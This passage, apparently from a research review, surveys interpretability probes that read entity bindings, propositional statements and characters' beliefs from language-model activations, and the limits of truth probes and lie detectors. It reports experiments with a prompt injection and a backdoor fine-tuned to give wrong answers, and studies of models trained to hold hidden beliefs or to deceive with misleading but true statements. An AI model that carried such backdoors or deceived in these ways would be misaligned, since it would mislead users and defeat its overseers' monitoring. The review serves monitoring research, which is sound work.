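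Some models did better than the probes. In a related test, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and two models with about 70 billion chose the current value in 76 to 82 percent of cases where the probe was wrong. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, so the models may resolve the conflict only later, as they write the value.

The old value also continues to affect behaviour. When Dokme and Heck hid the original mention of a value that the user had since replaced, the old value became less likely relative to the new one. The effect was less than half as large as when the old value was still current. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference. An outdated binding can therefore be decodable and affect the model's output without being the answer the model would give.

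A researcher who wants the current binding could probe after a question that names the entity, since the models seem to bring the facts together there. Dokme and Heck found that probes identified the exact value of a detail only 18 to 31 percent of the time just before the model acted, but 62 to 94 percent of the time once they had inserted the detail's name. However, the question changes the input, so the probe reads what the model computes when asked about the detail, which the model may not have represented anywhere before.

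## Propositional probes: reading whole statements from activations

If a model tags "Greg" and "nurse" with the same binding ID, a researcher who can compare the tags should be able to tell that Greg is a nurse, not just that the text mentions a nurse. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024; ICLR 2025) presents a method that does this. Its propositional probes output statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), each consisting of a relation, a name and an attribute.

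An earlier method required writing out every candidate statement. In 2021, Li and colleagues probed BART and T5 for the contents of beakers by turning each candidate into an English sentence and encoding it with the same language model. Their probe compared this encoding with the average activation over the words that had introduced the beaker. This is manageable in a small world, but the number of candidates grows quickly. The test world of Feng and colleagues has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which makes 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible statements. A propositional probe only has to detect the 131 words and determine which ones belong together.

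### A probe for each kind of word

Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. They trained four linear probes, for names, countries, foods and occupations. At every token, each probe outputs either a word from its list or "none". The probes read layer 20, because the middle layers held most of the information about a word at the word's own token.

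With suitable word lists, the probes would detect Greg, nurse, Laura and physicist in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", but they would not show who has which job.

### Finding the binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt computed the average difference between second and first binding IDs, which gives only one direction for names (Δ_E) and one for attributes (Δ_A). Feng and colleagues wanted the whole binding subspace, the set of directions the model uses to pair names with attributes. To find it, they erased the pairing from a text and then looked for the changes to the activations that restore it.

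Take a text in which Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand. The method changes the four activations as follows:

- Alice: h(Alice) + ½Δ_E + x
- Bob: h(Bob) − ½Δ_E − x
- France: h(France) + ½Δ_A + y
- Thailand: h(Thailand) − ½Δ_A − y

F(x, y) is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over one question about Alice and one about Bob. When x and y are both zero, the two names share the same ID, halfway between their original ones, and the two countries share the midpoint of theirs. The IDs then don't indicate who lives where, so F(0, 0) should be 0.5, which is chance.

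Changing x alone should not help, because the model can tell the names' IDs apart but the countries still share one. The same is true of changing y alone. The answers improve only when x and y change together in matching directions, which suggests the approximation

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy, where Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ at x = y = 0

The entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the answers improve when number i changes in the names and number j changes in the countries. This matrix of second derivatives is part of a Hessian.

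Suppose activations had only two numbers and H were [[0.4, 0], [0, 0]]. Setting both x and y to (1, 0) would raise F to 0.9, while setting x to (1, 0) and y to (−1, 0) would lower it to 0.1, because each name would match the wrong country. Changing the second number would have no effect, so the binding subspace would contain only the first dimension.

The real H has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. Feng and colleagues computed it from 20 short texts and factored it with a singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ. This pairs each name direction in U with an attribute direction in V. S lists the strength of each pair's joint effect on the answers, from largest to smallest, and the researchers kept the 50 strongest pairs.

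To check that these directions carry the pairing, they used texts with three people and exchanged only this part of the activations between two of them. With P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, Alice's new activation is

(I − P)h(Alice) + P h(Bob)

and Bob's is the reverse. Fifty dimensions were enough to make the model exchange the two people's countries. The exchange also worked for the third person, although H came from texts with only two. Random subspaces of any size failed. A subspace trained by gradient descent to make such exchanges work in texts with two people did not work between the second and third.

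### From similarity scores to statements

The score for two tokens s and t compares their activations inside the subspace:

d(s, t) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ = Σᵢ σᵢ² (uᵢ·hₛ)(uᵢ·hₜ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th direction in U and σᵢ is its strength. The score is high when both activations point the same way along the strong directions.

The formula uses the name directions for both tokens, although H has separate directions for attributes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a name and its attribute share a binding vector at around layer 15, but that it changes in later layers. The model appears to read the name's vector at about layer 15 and the attribute's at about layer 30. They therefore compute the score from layer 15 activations. They did not establish this account directly, and justify the choice by how well the probe works.

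Each attribute then goes to the name with which it has the highest score. Here is an invented table of scores for the two-sentence example:

| Invented scores | nurse | physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 300 | −150 |
| Laura | −200 | 250 |

Greg has the higher score in the "nurse" column, and Laura has the higher score in the "physicist" column. Both words are occupations, so the relation must be WorksAs, and the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). If Greg's score with "physicist" were 260, the rule would assign him both jobs and Laura none, because it chooses the higher-scoring person for each attribute separately.

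### Short stories and Spanish translations

Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on 512 texts made by filling a template with random facts, such as "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan." Each text contains six statements, which give the country, food and occupation of two people. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote such texts as one-paragraph stories and then translated them into Spanish.

For comparison, the researchers asked the model about each fact and restricted its answers to the word lists. They scored both methods by exact match and by Jaccard index. An exact match requires all six statements to be right, with no extra ones. The Jaccard index is the number of statements in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in either. If the output has five right statements and one wrong one, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

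| Text | Probe, exact match | Probe, Jaccard | Model's answers, exact match | Model's answers, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Story | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Replacing the binding subspace with a random one lowered the Jaccard index to between 0.29 and 0.33, about what we would expect from a probe that finds all the words but pairs them at random, since three right and three wrong statements give 3/9. The subspace from gradient descent did little better, at 0.34 to 0.39, but that comparison isn't entirely fair because it used a plain dot product without the weights in S².

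Many of the errors on stories are failures to recognise words. In the Spanish texts, the food probe found the right set of foods only 58 percent of the time, and the occupation probe found the right set of occupations 74 percent of the time. If the four word probes made independent errors, they would all be right on about 68 percent of the English stories and 35 percent of the Spanish ones. The exact-match scores of 55 and 26 percent are not far below these figures, so the pairing seems to transfer better than the scores suggest. However, the researchers chose the probes' thresholds using held-out stories and translations, so the transfer is not purely from templates.

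Long descriptions between a name and its country made no difference to the score. The probe also worked when a text listed both names before both countries. But when the countries came in the opposite order to the names, as in "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Peru, the former in Italy," it got both pairings right only 44 percent of the time. Independent guessing would give 25 percent, and pairing strictly by order would give 0. The subspace therefore seems to carry both the actual pairing and the order of mention, which fits the evidence for ordering IDs. In most of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76 percent.

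In texts with three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person's words from the third's, even though swapping their binding information worked. Feng and colleagues concede that the method may be too noisy for more than two entities.

### When the answers depart from the text

The method is mainly for monitoring models whose answers can't be trusted. Feng and colleagues tested it in three such settings. In the prompt injection setting, they put an instruction to give opposite answers before the text. In the backdoor setting, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts.

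| Setting | Probe, exact match | Probe, Jaccard | Model's answers, exact match | Model's answers, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, template | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Injection, story | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Injection, Spanish story | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Backdoor, Spanish story | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The injection had almost no effect on the probe and only a partial effect on the answers, whose Jaccard index of about 0.5 corresponds to roughly four right statements out of six. The backdoor made every answer wrong and reduced the probe's exact matches from 26 to 9 percent. The probe's Jaccard index remained far above the 0.29 for random pairings, but a monitor that gets the whole text right only 9 percent of the time would need considerable improvement.

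The third setting tested gender bias. Each text placed two people with different occupations, such as a nurse and a CEO, in different countries, then gave the gender of the person in each country. To connect "female" with the CEO, the model had to link both to the same country. The researchers compared the model's answer about the gender of the person in an occupation with the similarity scores between that occupation and the words "male" and "female".

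Dai and colleagues, whose 2026 study described the grid of entity and relation numbers, repeated this test on the same model with their own method. They used labelled examples to learn directions that predict an entity's number, then applied those directions to the activation at "female" to predict whether the word belonged to the first or second person. The table shows accuracy on texts that agree with the stereotype and texts that contradict it. Dai and colleagues estimated the first two rows from bar charts in the earlier paper.

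| Method | Agrees with stereotype | Contradicts stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similarity score | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Predicted entity number | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Feng and colleagues infer from the gap in the second row that gender bias affects the model twice, once when it binds the gender to a person and again when it answers. The newer result casts some doubt on the first effect, since the correct pairing was almost equally easy to decode from both kinds of text. The bias in the similarity score may come partly from an imprecise estimate of the subspace. But Dai and colleagues trained their method on correct pairings in texts with the same template, though with different words, so it may find information in the activations that Tulu-2-13B doesn't use. Their interventions, which showed that models do use the information the method finds, were on Llama3-8B-Instruct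 and Qwen3-8B.

### Does the model "know" the truth?

Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully and then answer unfaithfully. Their experiments do not show that the model knows the truth and hides it.

A model can't reliably give the opposite of the right answer without first working out the right answer, just as a person following the same instruction would need to understand the text. We would therefore expect the decoded statements from a model that has understood both the text and the instruction, and they don't show that it privately disagrees with its answers.

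The result still wasn't guaranteed, because the injected instruction came before the text and could have changed the activations at every later word. Fine-tuning could have changed them too. An instruction placed after the text could not have affected the probe, even if it changed the model's answers.

It is also unclear whether the probe reads what the model accepts or only the content of the text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that finding out what a truth probe measures requires test cases in which the possible targets disagree, and the same standard is useful here. The three settings separate the content of the text from the model's answers, but not from what the model accepts, because the model has no reason to doubt that an invented Carol lives in Italy. A better test would use texts that the model has grounds to reject, such as those that contradict well-known facts or have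 an obvious liar as narrator. If the probe decoded those statements just as readily, it would be reading the text's content.

Feng and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say they study faithfulness to information given in the context, not factual knowledge that a model learned in training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that a model can faithfully follow a false context. On this narrower reading, the model "knows" that Carol lives in Italy only in the sense that it has worked out what the text states about her.

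Adding a truth probe would not easily settle which statements the model accepts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They can also be unstable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that during role-play, a direction that had separated factual from non-factual answers reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general questions.

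In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) envisages a log of an AI system's attitudes over time. Each entry gives a statement and the system's attitude to it, such as a goal or a judgement held with 80 percent confidence. A propositional probe supplies only the statement, so it doesn't show whether the model accepts that statement, supposes it for the sake of a story, or attributes it to someone else.

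Chalmers also notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. The word probes rest on information alone. There is also evidence that the model uses the binding subspace, because the subspace was derived from how activations affect answers. But that evidence comes from ordinary questions, and in the three unfaithful settings Feng and colleagues only decoded the activations. One could swap two people's binding information after an injected instruction and check whether the wrong answers change accordingly. If they did, that would show that the model relies on the decoded pairings even when its answers contradict them.

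### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Chalmers considers the method suggestive but "highly regimented and far from open-ended". Decoded statements can contain only words from the four lists. The published lists include Laura but not Greg, nurse or physicist, so the probes could not decode the example Feng and colleagues use to introduce them.

The relations are also fixed, because the method infers WorksAs from the fact that a word is an occupation rather than reading the relation from the activations. Given a text in which Carol used to be a lawyer, or had always wanted to be one, the probe would still output WorksAs(Carol, lawyer) whenever it recognised the two words and joined them. Entity and relation numbers like those Dai and colleagues decode could help to separate different relations. They tried their method on Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, and could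 predict the numbers better for documents that resembled the training examples.

Feng and colleagues suggest extending propositional probes to larger worlds once researchers understand how models represent roles and changes of state. Changes of state are difficult because, as Tang and colleagues found, models often leave the original pairings in place. The current score isn't enough to identify roles, since d(s, t) always equals d(t, s). For "Alice deceives Bob", high scores could show that the three words belong together without showing who deceives whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* takes up this question for the J-space, a part of the activations tied to words the model is disposed to say.

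## Belief tracking: whose belief is represented

In a novel where Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, a character named Alice might believe he lost because she has been at sea. A language model asked about the real battle would also say he lost. If a probe decodes "Napoleon lost" from the model's activations, it may be reading Alice's belief or the model's own knowledge, and in either case the decoded statement is false in the story. Propositional probes don't distinguish between the two because their output doesn't include who holds the belief.

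Psychologists developed the false-belief task to test whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to predict where Sally will look for it. Such tests separate a character's belief from what is true in the story. They reveal little about a model's own beliefs, because the model's only information about an invented marble comes from the story.

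### Probes for a character and an all-knowing observer

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both points of view in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees this in one version of the story but not in the other. After the story comes a statement about what the pitcher contains, which may be true for Noor, for an all-knowing observer, or for both:

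| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True for Noor | True for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

They trained separate linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's column accurately. For Noor's column, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate.

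The second result implies that, where the probe succeeds, the activations already combine which milk the statement names with whether Noor saw the swap. Whether the statement is true for Noor depends on that combination, and a linear probe can't compute it from two separate signals, for the same reason that it can't tell whether two image patches belong to the same object.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Zhu and colleagues then added them to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions about similar stories. The last column shows how often a model was right about both versions of a story.

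| Model | Added direction | Character sees the change | Character doesn't | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | True for character | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | True for character, false for observer | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | True for character, false for observer | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

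The character's direction alone made almost no difference. The direction that separates the two points of view made Mistral much better at the task, but it hardly changed how often DeepSeek was right about both versions. It may mainly have made DeepSeek favour answers that contradict the facts of the story.

Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief, but their labels record only what is true in the story. The character's view is also harder to read reliably. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, while representations of other people's beliefs change when the prompt is reworded, even if the rewording shouldn't matter.

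### Three lookbacks

These probes don't explain how a model works out what a character believes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation in stories with two characters and two containers. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, unless the text says that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

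The question comes after the story, so the model has to store information from the story in a way that lets it find the right part later. It does this through a mechanism called a lookback, in which it makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information that may be needed, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer and address match, attention at the later token retrieves the payload from the earlier one.

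The references in the first two lookbacks are ordering IDs, which mark Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first state.

1. **Binding lookback.** The model copies the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they form the address. The payload is beer's own ordering ID. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt as the pointer. Attention finds the token filed under "first character, first object" and retrieves "first state".
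2. **Answer lookback.** "First state" now serves as the pointer, and the matching ID at "beer" is the address. Attention looks at the same token again and this time retrieves the word "beer".
3. **Visibility lookback.** If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model forms a visibility ID at that sentence. One copy stays there as the address, and another goes to the tokens of the question as the pointer. Attention looks back from the question to the sentence and retrieves information about Carla, probably her ordering ID. The model can then answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains.

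To test this account, Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM from four templates, with 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95 percent of questions correctly when neither character could see the other and 92 percent when the text specified who could see whom. They repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Many smaller models couldn't do the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 35 and 9 percent in the same two settings.

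Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of texts that the model answered correctly. The clearest experiment tested the answer lookback. In the original text, the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other text, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the run on the other text into the run on the original. In layers after 56, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already contained the word. In layers 34 to 52, it consistently changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original text, which is not the correct answer for either text. The copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original text.

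Another experiment tested the binding lookback. The researchers took the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from a text with the two sentences in reverse order and copied them to the same words in the original. Bob comes second in the reversed text, so the activations at "beer" there encode the second character and the second object, which in the original are Carla and her cup. As predicted, the model now answered "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. To find out whose belief is stored at "beer", a researcher would therefore have to decode the character's position in the order and then check which character has that position in the text.

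The evidence for the visibility lookback comes from replacing activations in a text where Bob can't see Carla with those from one where he can. Replacing only the activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those at the question and the text after it had the same effect, but only after layer 31. Neither was enough on its own in the layers between, but replacing both worked from layer 10 onwards. This is what we would expect if the model has two copies of an ID that must match. We are less sure what the lookback retrieves, because with only two characters it is hard to tell Carla's ordering ID from other information about her.

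These findings may not generalise far. CausalToM's instructions state when a character forms a belief, so the model doesn't have to work out that rule. No character in these stories holds a false belief either, since each container is filled only once and a character either knows its contents or doesn't. Prakash and colleagues found similar steps in BigToM, which includes false beliefs and is the source of the story about Noor. But the directions that carried the information differed, so a probe fitted on one set of stories might not work on the other. When stories had three characters, none of the three models could reliably handle statements about who sees whom.

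### One store of values for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that when a story contains both a character's false belief and the truth, a model keeps them in the same place. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the sentences in random order, and asked the model about either Anna's belief or the facts.

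They first looked for a small set of directions at the colour word that determine which colour the model answers with. In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, directions found using questions about belief worked 87 to 95 percent as well for questions about reality, and vice versa. These directions therefore represent the colour, but not whether it is real or merely believed.

A different set of directions, which they call a router, selects between belief and reality at the last token of the prompt. Given the unfinished sentence "The cup is", the model normally answers with the real colour. When the researchers copied in the router from a text about somebody's belief that a different object has a third colour, the model always answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than the third colour. When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B without replacing it, the model's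 accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96 percent to zero. The router also worked in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when "believes" became "reckons" or "is convinced", so it doesn't just respond to one verb.

A linear probe at the colour word could nevertheless identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The directions that control which colour the model gives don't include this information, so researchers who look only at those directions may find "blue" without any sign that it is only Anna's belief.

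Steele and colleagues also studied beliefs that the text doesn't state. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer in about 99 percent of cases. These inferred beliefs largely shared their colour directions with stated beliefs. The router experiments had only one believer per text, so they show how a model selects belief over reality, but not how it selects one person's belief over another's.

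### Outdated beliefs, photographs and copies

A signal that a belief is false may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stories in which Alice sees a food truck on one street, and the owner then drives it to another, either in her sight or out of it. In a second set of stories, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. A third set consisted of Python programs in which a variable holds either a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old value when the list changes, or a reference to the list itself.

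The researchers patched one attention head at a time and found two groups. One group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. The other, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. To see whether the first group used the same signal in all three tasks, the researchers took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date examples in each task and added it to 22 of these heads. In the belief stories, adding the difference from the photographs shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. The difference from the belief stories shifted it by 20.9, and the difference from the code by 15.6.

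The signal was less interchangeable in the other tasks. For the photographs, the belief direction had 68 percent of the photograph direction's effect, and the code direction had 23 percent. The experiment also doesn't rule out other heads that deal only with beliefs. Still, a probe on these heads could easily misclassify an old photograph as a false belief. It also wouldn't show whose belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave it to future work to test two characters with conflicting beliefs.

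They suggest that this signal determines whether the model needs the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves it. When they removed the difference between false and true beliefs from the last token's representation before it reached the retrieval heads, those heads shifted their attention from the truck's old location to its current one. Adding the difference to stories with a true belief had the opposite effect.

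### Changed wording and conflicting facts

Models that pass the standard tests have often failed when researchers changed small details. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a well-known example from 2023. In the original version of the test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should believe that it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the model still attributed the false belief to her. According to the survey, many such errors occur because the model misunderstands the situation, not because it fails to represent beliefs. A model might be able to track what a character sees but not infer that people can see through a transparent bag.

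Later tests used automatically generated stories, selected by searching for difficult ones. Sahin and colleagues cite accuracies of 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B on such stories. These figures exaggerate how fragile the models were, because the search selected stories that the models got wrong. Both models are also now old, and people sometimes fail on altered versions too.

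Known facts add a further difficulty because the model has its own answer about them. In an example from *Mechanist* (2026), a model correctly answers that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, but answers incorrectly when the prompt mentions someone who believes otherwise. The paper reports such failures in GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo models. It attributes them to interference between the fact and the person's belief, which seem to depend on different attention heads. The stories about cups and trucks can't reveal this kind of interference.

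### A probe that learned Alice's opinion

Researchers who want to find a model's own knowledge can't simply ask, because the model may repeat a misconception or deceive them. They also can't always label the right answers, especially if the model knows more than they do. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, tries to avoid the need for labels by relying on logic. For each question, it gives the model one text that ends with "yes" and another that ends with "no". It then trains a probe p on the two activations x⁺ and x⁻ to minimise

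[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second makes the probe choose between them instead of giving both 0.5. The hope was that few things in a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question fits the formula equally well. For example, a probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" whenever Alice thinks the answer is yes, and the reverse whenever she thinks it is no. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. Satisfying the formula therefore shows that the probe's outputs are consistent, but not whose opinion they represent.

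The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this with film reviews and the language model Chinchilla-70B. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on whether reviews are positive or negative. After each review, it gave her opinion, which they had chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Without Alice, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With her in the prompt, the methods accurately predicted her opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The same happened with simpler methods that look for the main direction or the main clusters in the activations.

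An irrelevant word could have a similar effect. When the researchers randomly ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", the methods did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of the probes instead identified the word perfectly. The methods seem to find the most prominent difference between the texts.

This makes it less clear that the first probe represented Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's verdict. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer for the final text, so there was no word to match. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still predicted her wrong answer for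 companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly predicted the true topic.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like knowledge, so researchers could find them all and then identify the model's own. Representing what many different people believe, including political groups, cultures and celebrities, helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own.

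### What labels can and cannot settle

Training a probe on statements with known answers avoids some of these problems. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested one such probe and contrast-consistent search, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The probe with labels was trained on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reports that adding negated statements lowered this probe's accuracy from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training on other negated statements didn't solve the problem.

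More varied training data could fix this failure, but the two philosophers also have a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would get the same score. Like Alice's opinions, what most Westerners believe is a consistent set of opinions held by someone other than the model.

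Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. To critics who argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't track the truth, they reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and still gave them many true beliefs. They prefer to look for beliefs inside the model because its behaviour provides little evidence of them. Models at the time only produced text, and offering a model a bet to test its beliefs would be pointless if it had no use for the money.

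That reason has become weaker, since models now carry out long tasks on computers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself but hard to tell which statement it believes. The paper suggests studying agents, whose actions might conflict with what they say. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts how the model responds to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, which supports describing them as having beliefs but doesn't locate those beliefs in the activations.

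Newer truth probes address some of the criticism. After earlier probes failed on negation, other researchers looked for directions that also work for negations and other logical combinations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tried to separate the model's beliefs from those of a character it plays. It had models play characters from the past and compared falsehoods that people of the time believed with falsehoods that they didn't. The direction that distinguished these was almost perpendicular to the direction of a truth probe. Activations can thus represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true, although this doesn't establish that the truth direction represents what the model believes.

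A harder test needs models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed them by reading the models' written reasoning. When 31 ordinary models lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the study had selected beliefs visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

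Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. To recognise this as deception, a researcher would need to know the model's belief about what its listener will believe.

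## Traits and emotions of two entities at one token

To compare what two people think or feel, a model may need information about both of them at the same token. The mechanisms for retrieving facts and beliefs mostly don't require this, because each token holds information about one entity and attention fetches the rest from other tokens. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a token also carries information about a second entity, and whether the model uses it.

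### A probe for several characters at once

Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits, such as patient, brave or organized. For example, one character, presumably an honest one, is bad at poker because his face gives him away. They collected the activation from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence. From each activation, the probe had to predict the trait of the character being described and the traits of all the earlier ones.

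A single linear classifier can't do this, because it gives the same prediction whichever character the researcher asks about. The probe therefore has several classifiers, which all the characters share, and a separate router for each character. The router decides how much weight each classifier gets. For an activation h, a character e and a classifier k:

- αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh) gives the router's weights for the classifiers.
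- zₖ = Wₖᵀh gives classifier k's scores for the 15 traits.
- pₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ zₖ) gives the predicted probabilities of the traits for character e.

For example, suppose Alice is patient, Bob is brave, and there are only these two traits and two classifiers. At the end of a sentence about Bob, the first classifier scores "brave" 4 and "patient" 0, and the second scores "brave" 0 and "patient" 4. If Bob's router puts 90 percent of its weight on the first classifier, his totals are 3.6 for "brave" and 0.4 for "patient", and the softmax converts these to a 96 percent probability that he is brave. If Alice's router puts 90 percent on the second classifier, the same activation gives a 96 percent probability that she is patient.

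Bogdan and Lindsey trained the routers and classifiers together, without assigning any classifier a role. In a probe with four classifiers, one came to specialise in the character described at the current token and another in the character described just before. They call the directions that these two classifiers read the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot, respectively. Both slots are sets of directions within one activation, unlike the slots in slot attention, where each object has its own vector.

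The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and good for the previous one. It did much worse for characters further back, except the first, whose trait remained decodable deep into the list. Over all pairs of characters and tokens, its accuracy was 29.7 percent with one classifier, 47.0 percent with two and 56.3 percent with four. The first two figures are close to the 27 and 46 percent expected if one classifier decoded only the current character's trait perfectly, two decoded the current and previous characters' traits perfectly, and the remaining answers were random guesses. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar jump from one classifier to two.

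The weights of the two main classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11. A probe that detects "brave" in the current character may therefore miss it in the previous one, even at a token where both characters' traits are decodable. Researchers often label a feature from the text where it is most active, so they could also mistake a feature that means "the previous character is brave" for one about Bob.

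In Smolensky's terms, "current" and "previous" look like roles and the traits like fillers. A tensor product would give the traits the same pattern of similarities in both roles, so if "patient" resembled "calm" in one role, it would in the other. The correlation between the two patterns was only 0.34, which suggests a code less regular than a tensor product, although a classifier's weights are indirect evidence of how the model encodes the traits.

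### What the model does with the previous character

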